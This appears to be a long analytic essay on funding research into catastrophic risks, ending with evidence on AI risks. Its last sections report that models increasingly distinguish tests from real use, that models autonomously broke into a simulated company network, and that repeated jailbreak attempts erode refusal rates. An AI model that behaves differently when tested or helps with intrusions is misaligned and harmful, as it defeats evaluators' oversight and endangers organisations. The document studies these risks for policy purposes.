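*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines which kinds of work are best done early. It begins with "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade on a specific problem may find that it was the wrong one, or that others would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

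Some other work is more valuable early. Finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens. Skills learned early can be used for more of a career, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in stages, each depending on the one before, although Ord was least certain how much this mattered. He recommended putting more effort into setting direction, training and growth over the following decade, and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, since that also helps to set the direction.

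His argument depends on the catastrophe being far off. For AI, he used a survey of 174 experts. Their median estimate of when there would be an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Twelve years have since passed, so even if those dates are right, the case for postponing specific work on AI is weaker than it was.

Ord later added a point from Cotton-Barratt that favours early work on specific risks. If a catastrophe comes soon, few people will have worked on preventing it, so each additional person makes more difference. Suppose the catastrophe has a 10% chance of coming after only 100 researcher-years of work on the problem and a 90% chance of coming after 10,000. Under logarithmic returns, an extra year of research is worth 100 times as much in the early case, which therefore accounts for over 90% of the expected value of that year's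 work.

### Research as a reason for delay

An industry that profits from inaction can use the value of waiting for more research as an excuse for delay. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to support research into smoking and health, and set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research, which funded scientists for over four decades. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, but the companies kept saying the question was open. A 1969 document from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson includes the line "Doubt is our product". In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

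Much of the research that tobacco companies funded was respectable science, including basic work on how cancer develops. A reviewer who read one proposal at a time could have approved it on its merits without noticing that no result would make the sponsor accept that cigarettes cause cancer. The same problem could arise with any catastrophic risk if the people creating it also pay for the studies.

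The tobacco case is a reason to attach conditions to research, not to do less of it. Before a study begins, its sponsor can state which result would lead to action and what will happen if the study is late or inconclusive. A government can also adopt cheap, reversible measures while the work continues. A sponsor who refuses to name any result that would change its policy has effectively admitted that the study's value for that decision is zero. (With calls to slow AI development, delay is the measure under debate, so further research could postpone it while the technology advanced.)

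Conditions like these also protect against the opposite mistake of ending research too early. Organisations that deliver an existing remedy have an interest in calling the science settled. If NASA had treated asteroid deflection as proven before the DART mission, it would have lacked the best evidence that deflection works.

### Why catastrophes can't be ranked one at a time

The usual way to choose among remedies is to fund every one whose benefit exceeds its cost. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that this can fail when the remedies are large enough to affect the whole economy. Martin and Pindyck measured the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avert it.

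In the simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Society would give up to 40% of its consumption to avert one while the other remained, and up to 60% to avert both. If averting each costs 35% of consumption, each passes the usual cost-benefit test on its own. But once society has paid to avert the first, it would give up only a third of its remaining consumption to avert the second, which is less than the 35% cost, so it should avert only one.

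The general rule is that benefits add while costs multiply. For a given set of catastrophes, let *B* be the benefit of averting each one and *K* its cost, both as proportional changes in welfare. Society should choose the set that maximises

(1 + sum of the *B*s) / (product of the (1 + *K*)s).

Suppose the first of three catastrophes has *B* = 1 and *K* = 0.5, and the other two each have *B* = 0.6 and *K* = 0.25. Averting only the first scores 2/1.5, or 1.33, which is the best result from averting just one. Averting all three scores 1.37. The best choice is to avert only the second and third, which scores 2.2/1.5625, or 1.41. A government that started with the most serious catastrophe and worked down the list would miss this option.

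Martin and Pindyck then applied the rule to seven real threats, using rough estimates of how often each would occur and how much harm it would do. The last two columns show which threats to avert at two levels of risk aversion. At the lower level, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and at the higher level it is worth 16 times as much.

| Catastrophe | Average interval | Cost of averting it (share of consumption) | Avert at lower risk aversion? | Avert at higher risk aversion? |
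|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 50 years | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Climate | 250 years | 4% | No | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | Yes | No |
| Floods | 6 years | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Storms | 7 years | 2% | Yes | No |
| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | No | No |

Each of the seven catastrophes passes the usual test on its own at both levels of risk aversion. At the higher level, a climate catastrophe joins the list because it is rare but very severe, while bioterrorism and storms drop off. Martin and Pindyck call the numbers speculative, especially those for terrorism and viruses, and the table is unsuitable as a list of priorities.

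The result also matters less for research budgets than the paper's title suggests. An asteroid programme costing $250 million a year takes about 0.0003% of world output, far too little to make other measures less affordable. The usual test works for measures that small unless their combined cost is large. A funder with a fixed budget still has to compare whole sets of measures, but only because it can't fund them all.

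However, the method can help a funder choose research. Martin and Pindyck, like Barrett, suggest concentrating research on the inputs whose uncertainty could change the answer. In their table, the answer for climate depends on risk aversion, which is partly a value judgement, so better climate science might not settle it.

### Resilient foods and AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) directly compares a better-understood remedy with AI safety. People could produce resilient foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, with little sunlight. These foods could keep people alive if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years. The proposed spending was roughly $100 million on planning, research and development. Both options therefore involve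 research, but the food work builds on processes that companies already use.

For food, the calculation multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the harm to humanity's long-term future and by the share of that harm the spending would prevent. For AI, it multiplies the risk of an AI catastrophe by the share of that risk one more researcher would remove, then divides by the cost of that researcher's career. Denkenberger and colleagues entered a range for each number and drew 32,000 random samples. They ran the food calculation twice, once with risk researchers' survey answers for several inputs and once with estimates from co-author Anders Sandberg.

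| | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Average loss of long-term potential from such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Average share of that loss the spending would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Chance that the next dollar does more for food than for AI | 98% | 99% |
| Chance that the 100 millionth dollar does more for food than for AI | 84% | 93% |

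The main inputs for AI were a community of 500 safety researchers, a 3% reduction in bad outcomes if the total work doubled, and a cost of $6 million per career. The comparison also assumed that AI safety would already have received $3 billion, whereas resilient foods had received less than $1 million. Because it used logarithmic returns for both, this difference in prior funding explains much of why the next dollar for food looks so valuable.

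The percentages are much less reliable than they look. Only eight of the 32 researchers surveyed replied. Four of them were affiliated with ALLFED, the organisation that ran the survey and works on resilient foods, and two had co-written the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this probably favoured food. The survey also put the average loss of long-term potential from a sudden 10% fall in food production at 13%, more than 400 times Sandberg's estimate of 0.03%, and no experiment or historical record can show which is closer.

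They tested how easily the result for the next dollar could change. Reversing it required setting three inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges in the survey version and five in Sandberg's version. But they varied only the food inputs. The AI side came from an unpublished model and depends entirely on the 3% figure, which is a guess about research nobody had done. The 98% is therefore the chance that food is the better use of money if the model's structure and ranges are right, which is a much weaker claim than 98% confidence that it is.

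The comparison is still useful for a funder deciding on a first grant. The case for an initial few million dollars for food rests on how little anyone had spent, which was easy to check. It doesn't follow that food should receive more money overall. In a companion study of measures against the loss of electricity and industry, Denkenberger and colleagues concluded that AI safety was more important and deserved more money in total, even though the first tens of millions might do more if spent on those measures.

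### Measures that help against several risks

Resilient foods could help after a supervolcanic eruption or an asteroid impact as well as a nuclear war. They could also help with smaller shocks, such as a crop disease or bad harvests on several continents at once. An assessment that considers only one of these risks will undervalue resilient foods, as Barrett found with his food stockpile.

Martin and Pindyck's method can treat the risks that a single measure averts as one combined catastrophe. In their table, averting bioterrorism separately is not worth 3% of consumption at higher risk aversion. But if the policy that averts nuclear terrorism also averted bioterrorism, society would get the second benefit at no extra cost. For a measure that reduces several risks by different amounts, the analyst can use the same approach by multiplying each risk's frequency by the share that the measure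 removes and adding the results.

A general measure can have weaknesses that a list of its benefits would omit. Many resilient foods need working factories, so they would be less useful after a solar storm that destroyed the power grid. A backup food supply might also make governments less afraid of nuclear war. Mikhail Gorbachev said that predictions of nuclear winter were one reason he reduced the Soviet arsenal. To account for this effect, Denkenberger and colleagues reduced the benefit by an average of 4% in the survey version and 0.4% in Sandberg's, based on a rough calculation from Cold War stockpiles.

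Such measures are attractive for poorly understood risks because a funder can choose them without settling how likely each catastrophe is. Denkenberger and colleagues argue that sudden 10% losses of food production would alone justify the spending on resilient foods, at $0.20 to $400 per expected life saved. If they are right, a better estimate of the chance of nuclear war would not change the decision to fund resilient foods, though it could still change a decision about Barrett's stockpile.

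## Avoiding overrating risks with weak evidence

People could describe countless risks that nobody has studied. A funder who takes every rough estimate at face value and starts with the risk that looks largest will tend to pick one whose estimate is far too high. This is the main objection to favouring poorly understood risks. The problem arises even if the people making the estimates are honest and unbiased, and it is made worse by the tendency Shulman described for worried people to write most of the papers.

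### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the top-ranked option is usually worth less than its estimate, even if estimation errors average zero across all the options. Each estimate is the true value plus an error, and options with large positive errors are more likely to rank first.

If three projects are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 such projects, it will be too high by about 2.

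Real differences between projects reduce the effect. If the true values of the three projects are 1 apart, the funder picks the best one 73% of the time but still overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. When the gaps are three times as large, the overestimate falls to 0.07. (The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.)

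A disappointed funder may still have chosen well. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the curse makes people overestimate the value of their choices, but doesn't necessarily make them choose wrongly. The option with the highest estimate is still the best bet if all the estimates are equally reliable, but estimates for catastrophic risks differ greatly in reliability.

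In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimated effects had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the 15 "grounded" charities and 200 for the 15 "speculative" ones. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice.

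| | Best-looking grounded charity | Best-looking speculative charity |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated lives saved | 194 | 388 |
| Lives actually saved | 155 | 78 |

A donor who ignored the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who followed the ranking.

The result depends on true effects varying equally in both groups. If the speculative charities had also varied four times as much in their true effects, their estimates would have deserved as much trust as the others. Research on catastrophic risks may have a similarly wide spread, since a few projects could avert an enormous loss while most achieve nothing. Nobody has a record of finished projects that would show how wide the spread is.

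### Adjusting an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, which means pulling an estimate towards a prior expectation, with a stronger pull when the evidence is weaker. Karnofsky made the same case to donors in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He gave the example of a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars and another with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, but someone who ranks by the average alone would choose the first restaurant. He also objected that ranking by unadjusted estimates gives people no reason to check them.

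If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution, with standard deviations *s*₀ and *s*, the weight on the new estimate is

*s*₀² / (*s*₀² + *s*²),

and the rest of the weight goes on the prior mean. The variance that remains is 1 / (1/*s*₀² + 1/*s*²).

Suppose a funder's past projects suggest a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Two new projects each have an estimated value of 10.

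| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1 | 10 |
| Weight on the estimate | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/104 = 0.04 |
| Adjusted value | 8.2 | 1.35 |
| Remaining standard deviation | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The project with weak evidence loses nearly all of its apparent advantage, so the case for acting on it is much weaker. But the funder remains more uncertain about it, which leaves more for research to resolve.

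### When weak evidence justifies a study

That remaining uncertainty is a poor argument for studying this particular project. The standard deviation was 2 before the estimate and is still almost 2 after it, so the funder has learned very little and would be about as uncertain about any other untested idea of the same kind.

As in the earlier example of A and B, the value of a study depends mainly on the funder's best alternative. The table gives the value of perfect information about the project with weak evidence and the share of the budget at which the funder would break even.

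| Value of the best alternative | Value of perfect information | Break-even share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 2% |
| 8.2 | 0.0001 | Practically nothing |

If the project with strong evidence can still use more money, a funder should fund it and skip the study. Once that project is fully funded, the next best option may be worth only 2, and a cheap, accurate study of the project with weak evidence becomes reasonable. The funder should also have some reason to think this project is better than other untested ideas, such as a plausible mechanism or support from unrelated lines of evidence. Ten independent estimates of 10, each as rough as the first, would raise the adjusted value to 3.6, but ten that relied on the same source would hardly change it.

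All of this depends on the prior, which is hard to defend. If its standard deviation were 20 instead of 2, the estimate for the project with weak evidence would also be 8.2. David Barry, commenting on GiveWell's post, showed how much the choice of prior could matter. He started from a published estimate of $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that it came from the top 5% of such programmes. The prior expectation was $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of programmes differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, and $260 if they differed by a factor of ten.

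Karnofsky thought that formal adjustments were usually too hard to do well, and preferred to present his intuitions as intuitions. Another option is to correct for a specific weakness in the evidence. According to titotal, GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence that it raises incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. Critics can dispute that number more easily than a general discount for "speculative" work, because they know what it corrects for. A general discount might also count the same weakness twice.

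### Pascal's mugging

Some arguments for studying a risk depend on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit, which no rough estimate can rule out. Bostrom (2009) illustrates this problem with a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, whose name comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An unarmed mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. The expected gain is almost 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

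Karnofsky answered this with shrinkage. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a value of *X* with an error just as large, the adjusted value is

*X* / (*X*² + 1).

A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 only 0.01, so the mugger weakens his case by promising more. In a comment on the post, Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but denied that a normal or log-normal prior suits this case. The formula discounts large claims so heavily because a normal distribution makes extreme values almost impossible. With a prior that makes them more likely, a bigger promise could still be worth more.

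In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) considered what happens if Pascal allows for mistakes in his probabilities. In the simplest case, half of muggers have a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest, half have a one in 10²⁰ chance, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. When he thinks he has met the more honest kind, he should therefore halve his estimate. He would then refuse an offer that had seemed to have an expected return of 1.5 times the price, but still accept one that had seemed to return 100 times. The discount is finite in all of Russell's models, so the mugger can overcome it by promising more.

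Russell also gave a reason to expect people to overestimate very small probabilities. Someone who is equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low will overestimate by a factor of 3.7 on average. A funder who averages several experts' guesses at the probability of an obscure catastrophe should expect the highest guess to determine most of the result.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaced the mugger's magic powers with arguments about human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that buying him a pint will keep a vaccine laboratory open and stop a plague that would kill everyone. Pascal gives the story a one in a quadrillion chance of being true. But if humanity survives, there could be ten quadrillion future lives, so buying the pint saves ten lives on average. Even if humanity is 99% certain to die out later from something else, it still saves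 a tenth of a life on average.

Defenders of research on catastrophic risks reply, as the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* does, that funding it is more like voting in an election than giving the mugger your wallet. Surveys of risk researchers suggest that an effective project lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by between 0.001 and 0.1 percentage points per billion dollars. In the middle of that range, a $1 million grant lowers it by about one in ten million. The effect is small because the grant is a small part of a large effort, and a thousand similar grants would have a thousand times the effect. But giving the mugger a thousand wallets would not make his story more believable. A reviewer can therefore ask whether much more money would make a project likely to succeed. If it wouldn't, the proposal needs better evidence before anyone multiplies its chance of success by the number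 of future people.

### Criticisms of existential-risk research

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the methods researchers use to study existential risk are not yet adequate and might even increase harm. They expand on this in a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which treats an existential catastrophe as the loss of a vast amount of future value. This view of value rests on particular beliefs, including that creating very large numbers of happy beings is good and that these beings might be better off as something other than human. Most people don't hold those beliefs, but a ranking of risks may implicitly depend on them.

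They also warn of "response risk", the danger that researchers' recommendations do more harm than good. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions, learn from fields such as disaster risk reduction, use more varied methods, and give the public more say.

One reply is that a field with unrepresentative values isn't much of a problem, because people with these beliefs direct a small share of the world's spending and other outlooks dominate elsewhere. This is a fair defence of a private foundation but not of a government, which spends everyone's money. The criticism of definitions also applies less to the U.S. Code, whose definition doesn't mention lost potential. Public participation may have drawbacks too, judging by how closely the EPA's spending followed public opinion.

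Response risk is a serious problem for any funder who compares measures by their benefits alone. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes work by her colleague Laura Duffy at the research group Rethink Priorities. In one of Duffy's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect on the risk, and a 55% chance that the effect is good if there is one. If the good and bad effects are equally large, the average benefit is

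0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.02

of the full effect. A project that could not backfire would achieve 0.2, or ten times as much. Research can backfire too. A laboratory that engineers dangerous viruses to prepare vaccines might also show someone how to make a weapon.

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argues that pessimism about risk undermines that claim, because a species that faces high risk every century probably has a short future. Suppose that each century is worth *v* and has the same chance *r* of ending in extinction. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and later risks stay the same, the gain is

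*f* × *v*.

Because *r* cancels out, halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it survives. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, cutting the present risk from 20% to 10% would be worth 100 centuries instead of half a century. Clatterbuck reports modelling by another colleague, Arvo Muñoz Morán, in which a time of perils followed by rapid growth made the future 110 million times as valuable as constant risk with no growth. But the belief that risk will fall so far is speculative, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has good grounds for it.

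Another reply leaves out the distant future. Duffy counted only the next 120 to 180 years and compared reducing risk with distributing malaria nets. Projects that lowered the risk by less than 0.015 percentage points per billion dollars were roughly as good as the nets, and much more effective ones were 10 to 50 times better. On those figures, some work on catastrophic risks is worth funding for the sake of people alive now and their near descendants.

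Thorstad's argument is mainly relevant to how much to spend on catastrophic risks in total. When a funder compares two risks that would both cause extinction, the value of the future cancels out, as in Barrett's model.

### Ambiguity aversion

People often dislike bets with unknown odds, even after allowing for the average payoff. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think there are fewer than 30 black balls. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they think there are more than 30. No single set of probabilities explains both choices, but in each case people chose the bet whose odds they knew.

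An ambiguity-averse funder may not always prefer to work on the well-understood risk. Suppose risk A has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and risk B has a chance between 1% and 15%, with a best guess of 8%. The funder can afford one of three measures. The first is a known remedy that halves A. The second is insurance, such as a store of food, that reliably halves B. The third is an untested measure that might remove any share of B from none to all, with a best guess of three-quarters.

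| | Remedy for A | Insurance against B | Untested measure against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk, on best guesses | 13% | 14% | 12% |
| Highest possible total risk | 20% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Smallest possible reduction | 5 points | 0.5 points | 0 points |

A funder who goes by best guesses chooses the untested measure. One who wants to limit total danger in the worst case chooses the insurance. One who wants to be sure the money makes a difference chooses the remedy for A. The last two both dislike ambiguity, but the second funder worries about what might happen to the world, while the third worries about wasting money.

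Planning for the worst case gives a lot of influence to whoever proposes the highest estimate. If the top of B's range were 9% instead of 15%, the remedy for A would also be the best protection against the worst case.

Clatterbuck adds that people who dislike ambiguity have a reason to fund research, since it can replace unknown odds with known ones. But if no result would change the funder's choice, such research gives only peace of mind. She also suggests that protective equipment and air filtration do well under several kinds of caution, because they are unlikely to backfire and are useful even without an extreme pandemic.

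### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making for people who can't agree on the odds. The analyst starts with several possible plans and uses a computer model to test each one under many combinations of assumptions. The analyst then finds the conditions in which a plan fails and revises it to cope with them. Finally, the decision-makers compare the revised plans and choose one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

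The funder in the earlier example again chooses between a certain cut of 4 units from A and a possible cut of 20 from B, but this time there is no agreed probability that B's measures will work. The funder could also spend a tenth of the budget on the stronger of the two studies described earlier, then put the rest into B if the result is positive or A if it is negative. The table gives the average reduction for each plan.

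| Chance that B's measures work | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Everything on B | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Half on each | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Study first, then choose | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 9.2 |

Studying first is never more than about 0.8 units behind the best plan, while A can be as much as 6 units behind, B 4 and an even split 3. People who disagree about B could therefore all accept the study without settling their disagreement.

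But somebody still has to decide which futures to include. If the table went up to 100%, studying first could fall 4.9 units short, and putting everything on B would have the smallest maximum shortfall. An analyst who leaves out an extreme case in effect gives it a probability of zero, and should explain why. The method also needs a model of what each plan would do, and such a model may not exist for the least understood risks.

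### Staged grants

A funder can limit the cost of being wrong by starting with a small grant and writing down in advance which results would lead to more funding and which would end the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a foundation is considering a proposal to prevent a supervolcanic eruption by drawing heat out of the magma through boreholes. It gives the idea a 5% chance of working and divides the work into three stages.

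| Stage | Work | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: $300,000 | Two teams model the cooling separately, using different assumptions | Both find that an achievable rate of cooling would lower the chance of an eruption | The teams disagree, or either finds that drilling could trigger an eruption |
| 2: $3 million | Engineers take measurements at existing geothermal wells | Heat flow falls within the range that both teams predicted in writing | Heat flow falls outside that range, or the results are unclear after two years |
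| 3: $30 million | Engineers design and test a full system | They meet separate safety and cost targets | They miss either target |

Assume the idea has an 80% chance of passing stage 1 if it would work and a 20% chance if it would not. For stage 2, the figures are 80% and 10%. The chance of passing stage 1 is then

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%,

and passing raises the chance that the idea works from 5% to 17%. The chance of passing both stages is 5.1%, and an idea that does so has a 63% chance of working.

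Suppose that, if the idea works, stage 3 does as much good as spending $90 million on the foundation's best alternative. It is then worth its $30 million only if the chance of success is above one in three, so the foundation should not start it before the idea has passed both earlier stages. Stage 3's average net benefit, counting the cases where the foundation never reaches it, is

0.051 × (0.63 × $90 million − $30 million) = $1.35 million.

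The first two stages cost $990,000 on average, because 77% of the time the foundation stops after spending $300,000. The plan therefore gains about $360,000. If the foundation had committed to both studies at the start, it would have spent $3.3 million for the same information, and the plan would have lost almost $2 million.

Under these rules, the foundation has a 1% chance of abandoning a good idea at stage 1 and a 0.8% chance at stage 2. The risk would be greater if the two teams' models had the same flaw. Working in stages also takes time, which matters if the catastrophe could happen soon.

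The foundation should ask someone with no stake in the project to judge the results, since researchers can nearly always find a reason to carry on. An unclear result should end the grant. The researchers can apply again, but the foundation should judge the new proposal on its own merits and ignore the money already spent.

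## Applying the method to artificial intelligence

"AI risk" covers several dangers that people understand to different degrees, so a single grade for all of them would mislead as badly as the EPA's single rank for hazardous air pollutants. Four dangers need separate grades: the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI systems, and a gradual loss of human influence as AI takes over more work and decisions. By December 2026, researchers had run substantial experiments on biology and cyberattacks but had much less evidence about the other two.

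### The evidence in 2024 and early 2026

In RAND's 2024 assessment, Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. Unlike an asteroid, AI has no physical effect of its own. It could contribute to a catastrophe by helping a malicious person or by influencing an important system, such as a nuclear command network, in ways its operators did not intend.

Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling of the risk. They called the likelihood of an AI takeover within 100 years unknowable, and saw "no compelling evidence" that one could happen within 30. They also cited surveys of machine-learning researchers, whose median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022. The 2019 survey used different wording, which may explain the dip. They took the surveys as a guide to what researchers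 believed and as a reason for more research.

Few people had described how an AI catastrophe would unfold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) criticised warnings of extinction for being vague and lacking a step-by-step account of how current systems could come to threaten humanity. Without that account, researchers can't tell which steps to measure or which ones a remedy might interrupt.

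More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). By February 2026, some of the risks it covers were already causing documented harm, and there was more evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks. But testing had become less reliable, because models could more often distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

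### Biological and chemical weapons

Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most published tests measured knowledge and planning. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, and nobody had run a large trial to see whether AI helps beginners acquire it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a randomized trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how someone builds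 a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the three core tasks | 27% | 12% |

AI made no significant difference to the main result, and the forecasters had expected far more people in both groups to succeed. AI users did get further through the individual steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

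So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success on the core tasks, and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. Suppose a funder had thought it equally likely that AI triples the odds or has no effect. If a trial like this gives a false positive 5% of the time, the negative result lowers the probability of a tripling from 50% to 22%. If the funder had instead thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, the probability of a doubling would fall only to 40%. The trial is therefore fair evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one.

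The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. But a determined group might use AI better than these volunteers did, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial. It had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which is some protection against the kind of doubt that the tobacco companies paid for.

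For chemical weapons, Willis and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a drug-discovery model for toxicity instead of penalising it. The model produced designs for new toxic molecules, but the researchers expected that making them would be a separate barrier.

The trial didn't test the companies' safeguards, because the participants used models without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Respirators and disease surveillance help against a pathogen whether or not AI was used to make it, so they are useful even if those safeguards fail.

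### Cyberattacks

Cyber evaluations are quicker and cheaper than laboratory trials because they run entirely on computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models a simulated company network and measures how far they can break into it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months on a harder one, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

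AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both models had solved Zero Energy. AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

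The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs are enough to draw a conclusion about the test itself, because if the true success rate were below about 78%, all 12 runs would succeed less than 5% of the time.

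Applying the result to real companies is harder. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, which was small, had no cloud services, and lacked one standard Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a larger budget could improve the models' performance. The configuration error is a reason to be careful with that description, because the models might have done worse without it.

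The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the centre responded within a day of the study's publication by advising organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

A test that a model always passes can't measure further improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, uses challenges that can still measure some improvement. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges. The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels may not match what is difficult for an AI system.

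OpenAI has measured how well at least one remedy works. It reports that, in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% still matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers high-risk, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

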